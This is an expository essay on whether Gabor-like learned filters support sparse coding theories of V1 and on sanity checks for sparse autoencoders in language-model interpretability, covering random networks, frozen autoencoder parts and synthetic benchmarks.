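The guess of 0.1 is also doubtful for 1996, because Linsker and Sanger had already obtained oriented filters in other ways, and Field had shown that Gabor-shaped sensors have sparse outputs on photographs. The recordings from cells were decades old, so the result did not predict them in advance. The only risk was that the algorithm might have produced something else. More rivals soon followed. In *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, submitted in November 1997, Rao and Ballard (1998) obtained such filters from a code designed to cope with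 shifts of the image.

The reply can justify some of the excitement in 1996, but a person who still gives the theory a 78% probability today has not taken the rival theories into account.

### One principle behind several methods

Perhaps the match supports something that the successful theories share. If we add up their rows in the table, the match raises the chance that one of the three is true from 75% to 98%. Brito and Gerstner defend a version of this view in which the shared principle is nonlinear Hebbian learning, which needs a positive selectivity index to work. They argue that it helps a biological interpretation if these filters are easy to learn, because a model can be wrong about some details of neurons and still learn the right filters. They also accept that studying how receptive fields develop cannot distinguish between the models.

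I think this is the best of the replies, because it shifts the support to a claim the evidence bears on. But the 98% depends on which rivals we include. If we add a fifth theory that does not share the principle but still produces the filters with probability 0.9, and start all five at 20%, the chance that one of the original three is true rises only from 60% to 74%. Windowed PCA might be such a theory, at least for single filters.

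The shared principle also mostly explains how a cell could acquire its filter, whereas a coding theory explains what the filter is for. Brito and Gerstner argue that learned outputs generally do not follow the distribution that sparse coding assumes, so we can't say that a model learned its features because they fit that assumption.

### Predictions about other things

A theory can also gain support from predictions unrelated to the shapes of V1 filters. Spratling (2012), in *Unsupervised learning of generative and discriminative weights encoding elementary image components*, argues this way for predictive coding, in which some units predict the input and others signal the errors. His earlier simulations had reproduced many response properties of V1 cells, as well as effects of attention, using filters specified in advance. The 2012 model learned Gabor-like filters from photographs, and a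 second stage learned to respond to corners, like some cells in the next visual area, V2.

The earlier simulations are separate evidence from the learned filters, and would support the theory even if the filters could not help choose between theories. But the simulations favor it over a rival only where the rival predicts something different. In Spratling's model, units compete to explain the input, and he describes predictive coding as a specific example of efficient coding. Some of the model's successes may therefore also support sparse coding.

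Predictions about V2, like the filters, can fail to distinguish between theories. In *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005) applied ICA to the outputs of simulated complex cells. The learned features combined edges at matching positions across spatial frequencies, and from this they derived a prediction about V2. When Brito and Gerstner used simulated complex cells as input to their own rule, a unit learned to respond to one orientation at neighbouring positions. All five of their nonlinearities scored this feature above the two alternatives they tried. They did not test pooling across frequencies, but their result suggests that testing predictions about V2 does not automatically separate the theories.

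Theories can also be tested on the effects of abnormal rearing, but Hunt and colleagues found that three models predicted these about equally well. Other predictions can count against a theory. If V1 filters are oriented in order to remove redundancy, orientation should remove a lot of it, but Eichhorn and colleagues measured only a small gain.

### Several goals at once

The calculation assumed that exactly one theory is true, but V1 could serve several goals. Suppose that sparseness and coherence over time each have a 50% chance of being a goal of V1, independently. Then V1 has both goals, only sparseness, only coherence, or neither, each with a 25% chance. Suppose also that the chance of a match is 90% if V1 has at least one of these goals and 5% if it has neither.

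By the same arithmetic as in the table, "neither" drops to 2% and the other cases rise to 33% each. Sparseness is a goal in two of those cases, so the chance that it is a goal rises from 50% to 65%. The same is true of coherence. The match now supports both theories, which it could not do when they excluded each other.

However, suppose we then learn from another experiment that coherence over time is a goal. The two remaining cases, "coherence alone" and "both", are equally likely, so the chance that sparseness is a goal goes back to 50%. The filters give no reason to add a second goal once one goal accounts for them.

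### Non-diagnostic does not mean false

None of these calculations leaves sparse coding less probable than it was at the start. The existence of rival theories removes most of the support that people thought the match provided, but it is not evidence against sparse coding in V1.

Physiologists can measure whether cortical activity is sparse without looking at filter shapes. According to Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, some experiments found sparse activity, others found dense activity, and others a mixture. They add that it isn't obvious what absolute standard of sparseness to use. The clearest finding they cite is a relative one, that responses to natural images become sparser when the image covers more of the visual field. Inhibition between neurons causes this change and also makes their activity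 less correlated.

That finding is more informative about sparse coding than another grid of edge filters would be. A linear filter's output cannot depend on what lies outside the filter, so a model made only of such filters could not reproduce the change. Sparse coding could reproduce it because its units compete. Contrast gain control might produce a similar change, so a careful test would have to compare the two in detail.

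### The full distribution of shapes

"Gabor-like" is a coarse description, and the filters of two theories may both fit it but have different proportions. Ringach compared these proportions for ICA and sparse coding. He mapped simple cells in macaques with rapid sequences of gratings and kept 70 of 107 measurements, discarding those that eye movements might have spoiled. He then plotted each cell by how many cycles fit into the width and length of its window. Both numbers are near zero for a blob.

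The cells lay roughly along a curve that ran from blobs to fields with several long stripes. Nearly all the ICA filters fell in one small area of the plot, so they were nearly copies of one shape at different sizes, positions and orientations. Sparse coding gave more variety, but both methods produced too many stripes and hardly any blobs. Sparse coding did better on phase, since its fields tended to be antisymmetric, like those of the sharply tuned cells.

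Ringach thought it premature to reject either theory on this evidence. The predicted shapes depend on how researchers choose and preprocess the images, which algorithm they use, and whether they train it on still images or sequences. He also suggested that squared error might be the wrong measure of a good reconstruction, or that simple cells might not represent the whole image.

His caution was justified for sparse coding. A later model, the sparse-set coding network, penalizes the number of active units (an L0 penalty). Zylberberg and colleagues report that it learns the full range of shapes found in V1: small blobs, Gabor-like filters and long edge detectors. Changing the version of sparseness therefore removed the mismatch, which was evidence against only the earlier version.

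The variety of filter shapes doesn't by itself show that V1 limits the number of active cells, because network size matters too. Zylberberg and colleagues mention that a model with the ordinary L1 penalty learns a similar variety if it has four times as many units as pixels, though nobody had compared that model with the cells quantitatively. Brito and Gerstner warn about the effects of network size and preprocessing, which they think probably explain the differences in shape between ICA and sparse coding.

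The measurements that learned filters are compared with can also differ between studies. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* reports that cells in cats only partly reproduced the macaque pattern. Few or none had the largest numbers of cycles, and those with more cycles were scattered instead of following a curve. This could be a difference between species, or it could come from the stimuli, because cells with very narrow tuning may respond well to gratings but poorly to the natural images used in the cat study.

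### A spiking model that learns blobs

In *Sub-Optimality of the Early Visual System Explained Through Biologically Plausible Plasticity*, Chauhan, Masquelier and Cottereau (2021) ran the shape test on ICA, sparse coding and a model based on spike timing. They trained all three on the same 100,000 patches of natural scenes, each 15 by 15 pixels.

The spiking model first passes a patch through on-centre and off-centre filters. A stronger filter output produces an earlier spike, and only the earliest 10% of spikes reach the 225 model neurons. A neuron fires when the strengths of the connections that have delivered spikes add up to a threshold. Those connections then become stronger, and the neuron's other connections become weaker. When one neuron fires, it resets all the others, so they compete during learning. The learning rule contains no reconstruction error and no explicit penalty on activity.

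Chauhan and colleagues counted how many units had fewer than half a cycle in both width and length, which makes a field compact, with few stripes. They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits per cell that one would need to describe the macaque shapes using a code designed for the model's shapes. Lower is better:

| | Compact fields | Divergence from macaque shapes | Most common orientation bandwidth |
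|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque cells | 59.1% | – | 19.1° |
| Spiking model | 82.2% | 3.0 bits | 15.1° |
| ICA | 10.7% | 14.6 bits | 9.1° |
| Sparse coding | 4.0% | 8.4 bits | 8.5° |

The spiking model is closest to the cells in every column, though it has too many compact fields. The orientation result is perhaps more interesting than the shapes, because Chauhan and colleagues obtained it by simulating an experiment with gratings and compared it with a separate set of 308 cells. But the shape and orientation results are not independent, since compact fields tend to have broad tuning.

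Which of the other two is closer to the cells depends on the measure. ICA has a closer share of compact fields, but sparse coding has a lower divergence. When only the number of cycles across the stripes is compared, the divergence is 1.4 bits for sparse coding and 1.3 for the spiking model. Sparse coding does worse than the spiking model overall mostly because its fields are too long.

The models in the comparison also differed in more than their learning rule. ICA received 150 principal components, sparse coding received images with the finest detail filtered out, and the spiking model received separate on and off signals. Sparse coding had no more units than the patch had pixels, whereas the versions that learn diverse shapes have more. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that later models can minimize a reconstruction error and still get similar shapes by adding a threshold or a similar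 nonlinearity.

### Theories and their settings

Detailed data can give enormous odds in favor of one model over another. Of the 93 macaque cells in the comparison, 55 had compact fields. If we treat each model's percentage of compact fields as the probability that a cell is compact, the odds favor the spiking model over sparse coding by more than 10⁴⁰ to one. These odds don't justify that much confidence in a theory, because they compare two computer programs with fixed settings, and a theory covers many possible programs. To get the probability of the data under a theory, we would have to average over all the settings the theory allows, weighted by how plausible they are. This average is much harder to calculate, and using it could easily reduce decisive odds to modest ones.

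In fact, sparse coding and spiking are not even alternatives. The model of Zylberberg and colleagues, SAILnet, is both. It has 1,536 spiking units for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and its learning rules do three things:

- strengthen the inhibition between two units that fire together more often than a target level
- strengthen a unit's connections to the pixels that were bright when it fired
- raise the threshold of any unit that fires more than 0.05 times per image on average

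SAILnet's learning rules use only information available at the connection or in the unit itself. The network learned the same three kinds of receptive field shape as the sparse-set coding network, so we cannot use a blob-shaped field to determine whether V1 follows a spiking rule or a sparse coding principle.

A cleaner design changes one assumption and keeps the rest. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) compared two models that differ only in how image components combine: one adds them, and the other lets them cover each other, as real objects do. Both models predicted many Gabor-like fields, but the predicted fields differed significantly overall, and the model with occlusion used a much sparser code. Those differences must come from the assumption about occlusion.

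A dispute about grid cells also concerns how much results depend on settings. These cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of a set of places forming a triangular lattice. Several groups trained networks to track position from movement and found units with similar patterns, which they took as support for theories about what grid cells do. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tried many settings and argued that the patterns depended more on particular choices by the researchers, such as how the training target encodes position, than on the task. Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their earlier theory already explained which settings work. If the patterns need both the task and those choices, a match supports the combination, and researchers must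 justify the choices separately.

### Predicting responses to new images

Researchers can also test a model on each cell separately, by fitting it to the cell's responses to some images and checking its predictions for the rest. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, did this for V1 cells in two macaques, using up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns such as bars, curves, corners and crosses.

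Their models were small networks whose first layer was one of several sets of filters. One set came from sparse coding of photographs and another consisted of Gabor functions. These stayed fixed while the rest of the network learned to predict one cell. A third kind of network learned its own first layer from the cell's responses. For the first monkey, the average correlations between predicted and actual responses were:

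| First layer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 24 sparse coding filters | 0.453 |
| 24 Gabor filters | 0.377 |
| Gabor filters and centre-surround filters | 0.395 |
| 9 filters learned from the cell's responses | 0.448 |

The sparse coding filters did better than the Gabor filters because this version of sparse coding learns corners, curves and other complex shapes as well as Gabor-like filters. Its advantage in the first monkey was 0.09 for cells that preferred complex patterns and 0.035 for cells that responded well to simple bars or edges. If Wu and colleagues had scored the sparse coding filters by their resemblance to Gabor functions, the complex shapes that helped would have lowered the score.

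This is better evidence for sparse coding than a match by eye, because the filters were learned from photographs and then helped to predict the responses of real cells. But they were compared only with a standard set of Gabor filters, not learned from images, and not with filters from ICA or another learning method. The result shows that more varied filters are useful, and a rival method that learns varied filters might do as well. A better comparison would give each theory the same number of filters and the same later layers. It would also use photographs as test images, since corners and crosses may favour filters with those shapes.

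### Effects that nobody fitted

Researchers adjust many details of a model while looking at its filters, so its other behaviour is often a fairer test. For example, Olshausen and Field predicted that simple cells' responses should deviate from a weighted sum of their inputs. Experimenters can test this by showing a cell two patterns separately and then together. Slow feature analysis also predicts that changing how images move should change how cells are tuned.

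Zylberberg and colleagues looked for such effects in SAILnet. After training on photographs, the strengths of its inhibitory connections had a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Physiologists had found this distribution for excitatory connections in the visual cortex of rats, but nobody had measured the strengths of inhibitory ones, so the prediction came before the data, unlike the match with edge filters.

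The units' average firing rates also varied widely, even though the learning rules push every unit towards the same rate. This is partly because learning changes the thresholds in jumps, so at any moment some units are above the target rate and others are below it. We should be careful with this result, because the size of the jumps is a setting and a different size could give a different spread.

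It would be worth working out what distribution the rival models predict before anyone measures the inhibitory connections. If the rivals also predict a lognormal distribution, the measurement could rule out all the models but could not choose between them.

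## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

A sparse autoencoder applies sparse coding to the activity inside another neural network instead of to photographs. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the features that language models represent. Nobody knows the true features, so researchers often judge the ones they find by whether a person or another language model can interpret them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same procedure to networks with random weights, and the features often seemed about as interpretable as those from trained networks.

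### From photographs to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token by a vector of activations, one per unit. These activations are hard to interpret individually because one unit often responds to unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a unit that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

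A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It approximates an activation vector **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is a learned direction, and each f is the activity of one latent. The latents come from a single layer of weights,

**f** = ReLU(W(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

where **c** is another constant vector and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Bricken and colleagues trained the weights to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's. A newer version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token.

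Apart from the constant **b**, the penalized version has the same cost function as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding with the penalty |s|. In sparse coding, the coefficients inhibit one another until they settle, whereas the autoencoder computes them in one pass. Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it could handle the 8 billion activation vectors they trained on. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the network could not access.

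In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company, cited Olshausen and Field's sparse coding as a possible way to identify the features in superposition. They made artificial activations from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and an autoencoder recovered almost all of the features when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. As with Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images, this success does not show whether real activations have such components. The Conjecture team also warned that an autoencoder with a weak penalty can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features.

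Heap and colleagues also cite Olshausen and Field for the claim that sparse coding can explain the receptive fields of simple cells. Since many other methods produce the same filters, this precedent is weaker support for sparse autoencoders than it might seem.

### Scoring latents by their descriptions

People judged sparse codes by their readability before anyone applied them to large language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that made word vectors sparser and then tested how coherent people found the resulting features. In one study, precision on such a test rose from 46% to 92%. Klindt and colleagues explain that researchers need interpretability as a proxy because they don't know the true variables.

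Bricken and colleagues also spent some time looking for an easily measured sign that an autoencoder was working, like the test loss in ordinary machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. Reading every latent is not practical either, since a dictionary often has tens of thousands of them. Researchers therefore automate the reading:

1. Collect passages of text in which the latent is active.
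2. Have a language model write a description of what these passages have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and test how well it can tell where the latent is active.

The result is the auto-interpretability score. In the original version of step 3, the model predicts the latent's activity at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing, a test that needs less computation. The model sees several passages with marked tokens. In some passages the latent was active on the marked tokens, and in others it was not. The model then identifies the correctly marked passages. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model rates a random correctly marked passage above a random incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1.

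### The same procedure without learning

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, and the matrix that turns its final activations into predictions
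- the "step-0" model, saved before any training
- a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces the embedding of every token with fresh noise each time the token occurs

Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text. The autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, or 262,144 latents for the largest model, and 32 latents were active for each token. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder.

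Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained version narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores also do not distinguish trained from random models at 410 million parameters.

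The paper also lists 16 latents with their scores for each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for each of the two models with replaced weights, 0.84 for the step-0 model and 0.49 for the control. Sixteen latents are too few to rank the first four versions, but the control clearly scores lower than all of them.

Measures of reconstruction gave broadly similar results, with the random models closer to the trained model than to the control. The models with replaced weights were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was, perhaps because the replacement preserves the size of the weights. The choice of random network therefore affects the comparison, and an untrained network may differ from a trained one for reasons unrelated to what the network learns in training.

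The results held with ten times as much training text in two of the models, and with different numbers of latents in another. One of these checks also shows that the auto-interpretability score depends little on the quality of the autoencoder. One autoencoder for the 1-billion-parameter model had only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries, with four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard autoencoder, but its latents got similar scores.

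Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision. If a method highlights the same parts after the weights are randomized, the highlighting can't be evidence of what the network learned.

Heap and colleagues kept the method and the text the same but changed the network under study, so their experiment tests whether a readable latent reflects something the network learned or something already present in its input. Comparisons between coding theories instead change the method and keep the data fixed, as when K-means and sparse coding both learn edge filters from the same photographs.

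### Why text might be enough

Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse before it enters the network, because any particular word or concept is rare. Suppose an activation vector is

**x** = D**z** + noise

where **z** lists the strengths of the features, most of which are zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. A layer that multiplies **x** by a weight matrix W produces

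W**x** = (WD)**z** + W · noise

The features in **z** are exactly as sparse as before. Only their directions have changed, and the autoencoder has to learn the directions anyway.

For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and W turns (a, b) into (a + 2b, b − a). The new directions are (1, −1), (2, 1) and (3, 0). If only the third feature is active, with strength 2, the input is (2, 2) and the output is (6, 0), which is 2 times the third new direction. The output still has one active feature with the same strength, even though W was not trained. An autoencoder could find that feature as long as W does not map different directions to nearly the same one.

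In a random network, **z** might represent little more than the current token's identity. Even a random embedding gives the word "vegetables" the same vector every time, so a latent can learn to detect that vector. The autoencoders in this study also take their input from the residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. A trace of the token's identity can therefore survive many random layers.

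The control removes this regularity by giving "vegetables" a different vector each time. It keeps the trained weights, but its latents score at chance. So in these experiments, trained weights did not produce readable latents without consistent input, although random weights with consistent input did.

The matrix argument is exact only for multiplication, but a language model also has nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues therefore took artificial sparse data like the Conjecture team's, along with Gaussian data of equal mean and variance, and passed both through a small random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Before the data passed through the network, an autoencoder could describe the sparse data with much less activity than the Gaussian data at the same accuracy. Afterwards, the sparse data had only a slight advantage, which suggests that the random network made its outputs fairly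 sparse whatever the input was. Vectors representing English words and their Gaussian counterparts also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network.

Random layers might therefore preserve sparseness, increase it, or do both, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. An increase could help explain the good reconstructions, but it would do less to explain the readable latents, since a sparse code for Gaussian noise has no connection to words.

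### What did separate the networks

Heap and colleagues expected a trained network to have more abstract latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the passages in which a latent was most active, added up its activity for each token, and computed the entropy of the result. The entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token, and it increases as the activity spreads over more tokens. For the latents printed from the largest model, the averages are:

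| Network | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step-0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The larger samples followed the same pattern. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, while latents in random networks still responded to only one or a few. In layer 24 of a random network, one latent responded only to the word "vegetables", and its description scored 0.96. In layer 20 of the trained network, a latent whose description scored 0.90 responded to the beginnings of surnames, including those of the actors Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie.

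Entropy is more useful in combination with the score than alone, because the control's latents also have high entropy but are meaningless. Of the printed latents, 10 of the 16 from the trained model and 37 of the 48 from the three random models score above 0.8. If we also require an entropy above 0.4, four latents from the trained model remain and none from the random models or the control. I chose these cut-offs after seeing the numbers, so the exact counts mean little, but Heap and colleagues report the same pattern in a larger sample. In random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores, while the trained network had some latents high on both measures.

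Averaging the scores hides this difference and may favor the random networks. In layers 16 to 28, the printed latents' scores average 0.79 for the trained model and between 0.87 and 0.90 for the random ones. The language model can easily describe a latent that responds to one word, but it has more chances to get a more abstract latent wrong.

The descriptions are also unreliable, and can make a latent's score too high or too low. In one random network, the five passages printed for a latent all mark the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". The language model's description, "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946. A latent in the trained network responded to the company name Procter & Gamble, but its description, which scored 0.713, mentions only fragments of words. The printed passages may differ from those used in the test, so we can't tell exactly what went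 wrong, but a score clearly depends on the description as well as the latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticizes scores that combine the two and proposes measures that don't need a written description. Such measures could fix the problem with Procter & Gamble, but a latent in a random network that detects "vegetables" should still do well on them.

### One-layer models and board games

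Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In one, Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues report that auto-interpretability scores distinguished the two effectively, and they consider this consistent with the gap they found in their own smallest models.

Model size might not be the only reason. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the activity of 512 units inside the model's single layer, not on the residual stream. Those units apply a nonlinear step to their input, so the identity of the token may be harder to recover from them when the weights are random. The number of single-token latents in a sample can also affect the comparison. A fair test of model size would use the same part of each network and the same scoring method.

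*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2024) reports the other exception, in networks trained on games. For chess, autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute this to a difference between language and games. A rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so sparseness in text is related to meaning. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no single move in the record represents it.

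This explanation is plausible, and it fits the matrix argument, since a random network can preserve only what is already in its input. Chess also allows a stricter test, because the moves determine where every piece stands. Researchers can compare a latent with a known fact about the board rather than judging whether a description of the latent sounds sensible. The clearer result could therefore come from the data, the test, or both.

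### What a random network can rule out

The autoencoders may be describing random networks correctly. A random network carries information about its tokens, and a latent that detects "vegetables" captures part of that information. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders find anything more in trained networks. The four printed latents that combine a high score with high entropy are better evidence of learning, though entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness.

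The objection also doesn't justify every inference from readable latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models, because autoencoders find similar ones in different models. But autoencoders trained on two random networks could both find a latent for "vegetables" if the networks were given the same text, even though neither network had learned anything. To show that training produces the similarity, researchers would have to compare the similarity between trained networks with the similarity between random ones.

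A latent's effect on the rest of the network is a more demanding test than its description. Bricken and colleagues say that a good set of features should also have understandable effects on later layers, and that these effects should match the features' descriptions. Their training procedure does not use these effects, so the effects can serve as an independent check. If a latent in a trained model represents Procter & Gamble, strengthening it should make the model more likely to produce words related to the company. There is no reason to expect the same change in a random network to do this, because the network never learned which words go together.

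Other common measures also need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He checked how much their results vary across repeated tests of the same autoencoder, whether they match the truth on artificial data, and whether they distinguish earlier stages of training from later ones. Two of the measures failed more than one of these checks at their usual settings. A measure could pass all three and still give a random network a good score, because none of the checks changes the network under study. Tests on random networks also can't show whether an autoencoder needs to learn its own weights. That requires baseline autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values, like those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

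## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts, and clustering as a rival

A sparse autoencoder has two learned parts. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept one of these parts at or near random values and trained the rest. Heap and colleagues had randomized the network under study, whereas this experiment randomizes the autoencoder. Several standard scores fell surprisingly little, but how much this shows depends on which part was random and how strictly it was fixed.

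### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations, for which they knew every feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. The autoencoders also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the truth. A feature counted as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.)

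They compared TopK autoencoders with three other types. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka is also trained to reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone.

When all the features were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three types found almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With very unequal frequencies, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction scores could not distinguish them. Yet TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

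Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder, because real features are correlated. But their test is harsh in another way. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features can make an inactive one look active with a strength of around √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. I estimate that about 40 inactive features will look stronger than a typical active one. Their main experiment on a real model has 160 active features out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, for which the same estimate gives about 5. This is only a rough guide, because real features are not random directions.

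*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form trees, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because a real language model presumably has more features than any autoencoder has latents.

No type of autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computed an F1 score, which is high only if the detector gives few false alarms and misses few cases. The best type, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97. The type that reconstructed its input best matched the features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failures to the autoencoders and their training, since the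 features here really are directions.

When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so neither result is enough yet to recommend one type.

### Freezing half of an autoencoder

The main experiment used activations from two openly available language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Besides ordinary autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues trained three baselines:

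- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction, and the encoder learns when to use it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which inputs drive each latent, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They scored each autoencoder in four ways. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Auto-interpretability is measured here as the share of passages that the language model classifies correctly. Probing picks the one latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as a profession, and measures how well it classifies new texts. Guessing scores 0.5 on both auto-interpretability and probing. For editing, they replaced some of the latent values for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit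 makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak.

These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on the middle layer of Gemma, with 160 latents active:

| | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
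| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's text gives no average interpretability score for the last two. According to its abstract, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline in the table does that well on both.

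Korznikov and colleagues also tested a later layer of Gemma and one layer of Llama. Across all three layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

The probing test is also noisy. Chanin repeated it five times on one autoencoder and calculated that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The frozen decoder scores 0.029 lower than the fully trained version. Averaging over three runs reduces the noise, but a gap this small is still hard to interpret.

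### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training on reconstruction and editing, so it matters how random its directions really are. The following calculation is mine. Let **r** be a latent's random starting direction and **t** a direction that would be useful for describing the data, both of length one. In 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so we can treat **r** and **t** as perpendicular. The latent can then move to

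**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**t**

This vector has length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the starting point, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the useful direction **t**, about thirty times what chance would give. If four latents start in different places, all move towards **t** in this way and are equally active, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a higher cosine similarity with **t**, 0.83.

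Korznikov and colleagues describe the changes to the directions as "vanishingly small adjustments". They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any soft-frozen latent could point exactly at an arbitrary feature. A latent could still point partly towards the feature.

They also tried stricter limits, and their results show how much a little freedom is worth. In this table I have added the second column, and the last row is a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

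| Required similarity with the start | Possible similarity with a useful direction | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Even with the 0.95 limit, the soft-frozen decoder closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen decoder and full training, and most of the gap in editing. Its success on these two measures therefore depends on learning its directions. On probing, however, the completely frozen decoder did slightly better than the soft-frozen ones.

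The frozen decoder in the earlier table did better at reconstruction, at 0.570, because its random directions had the same covariance as the activations and so already contained some information about the data.

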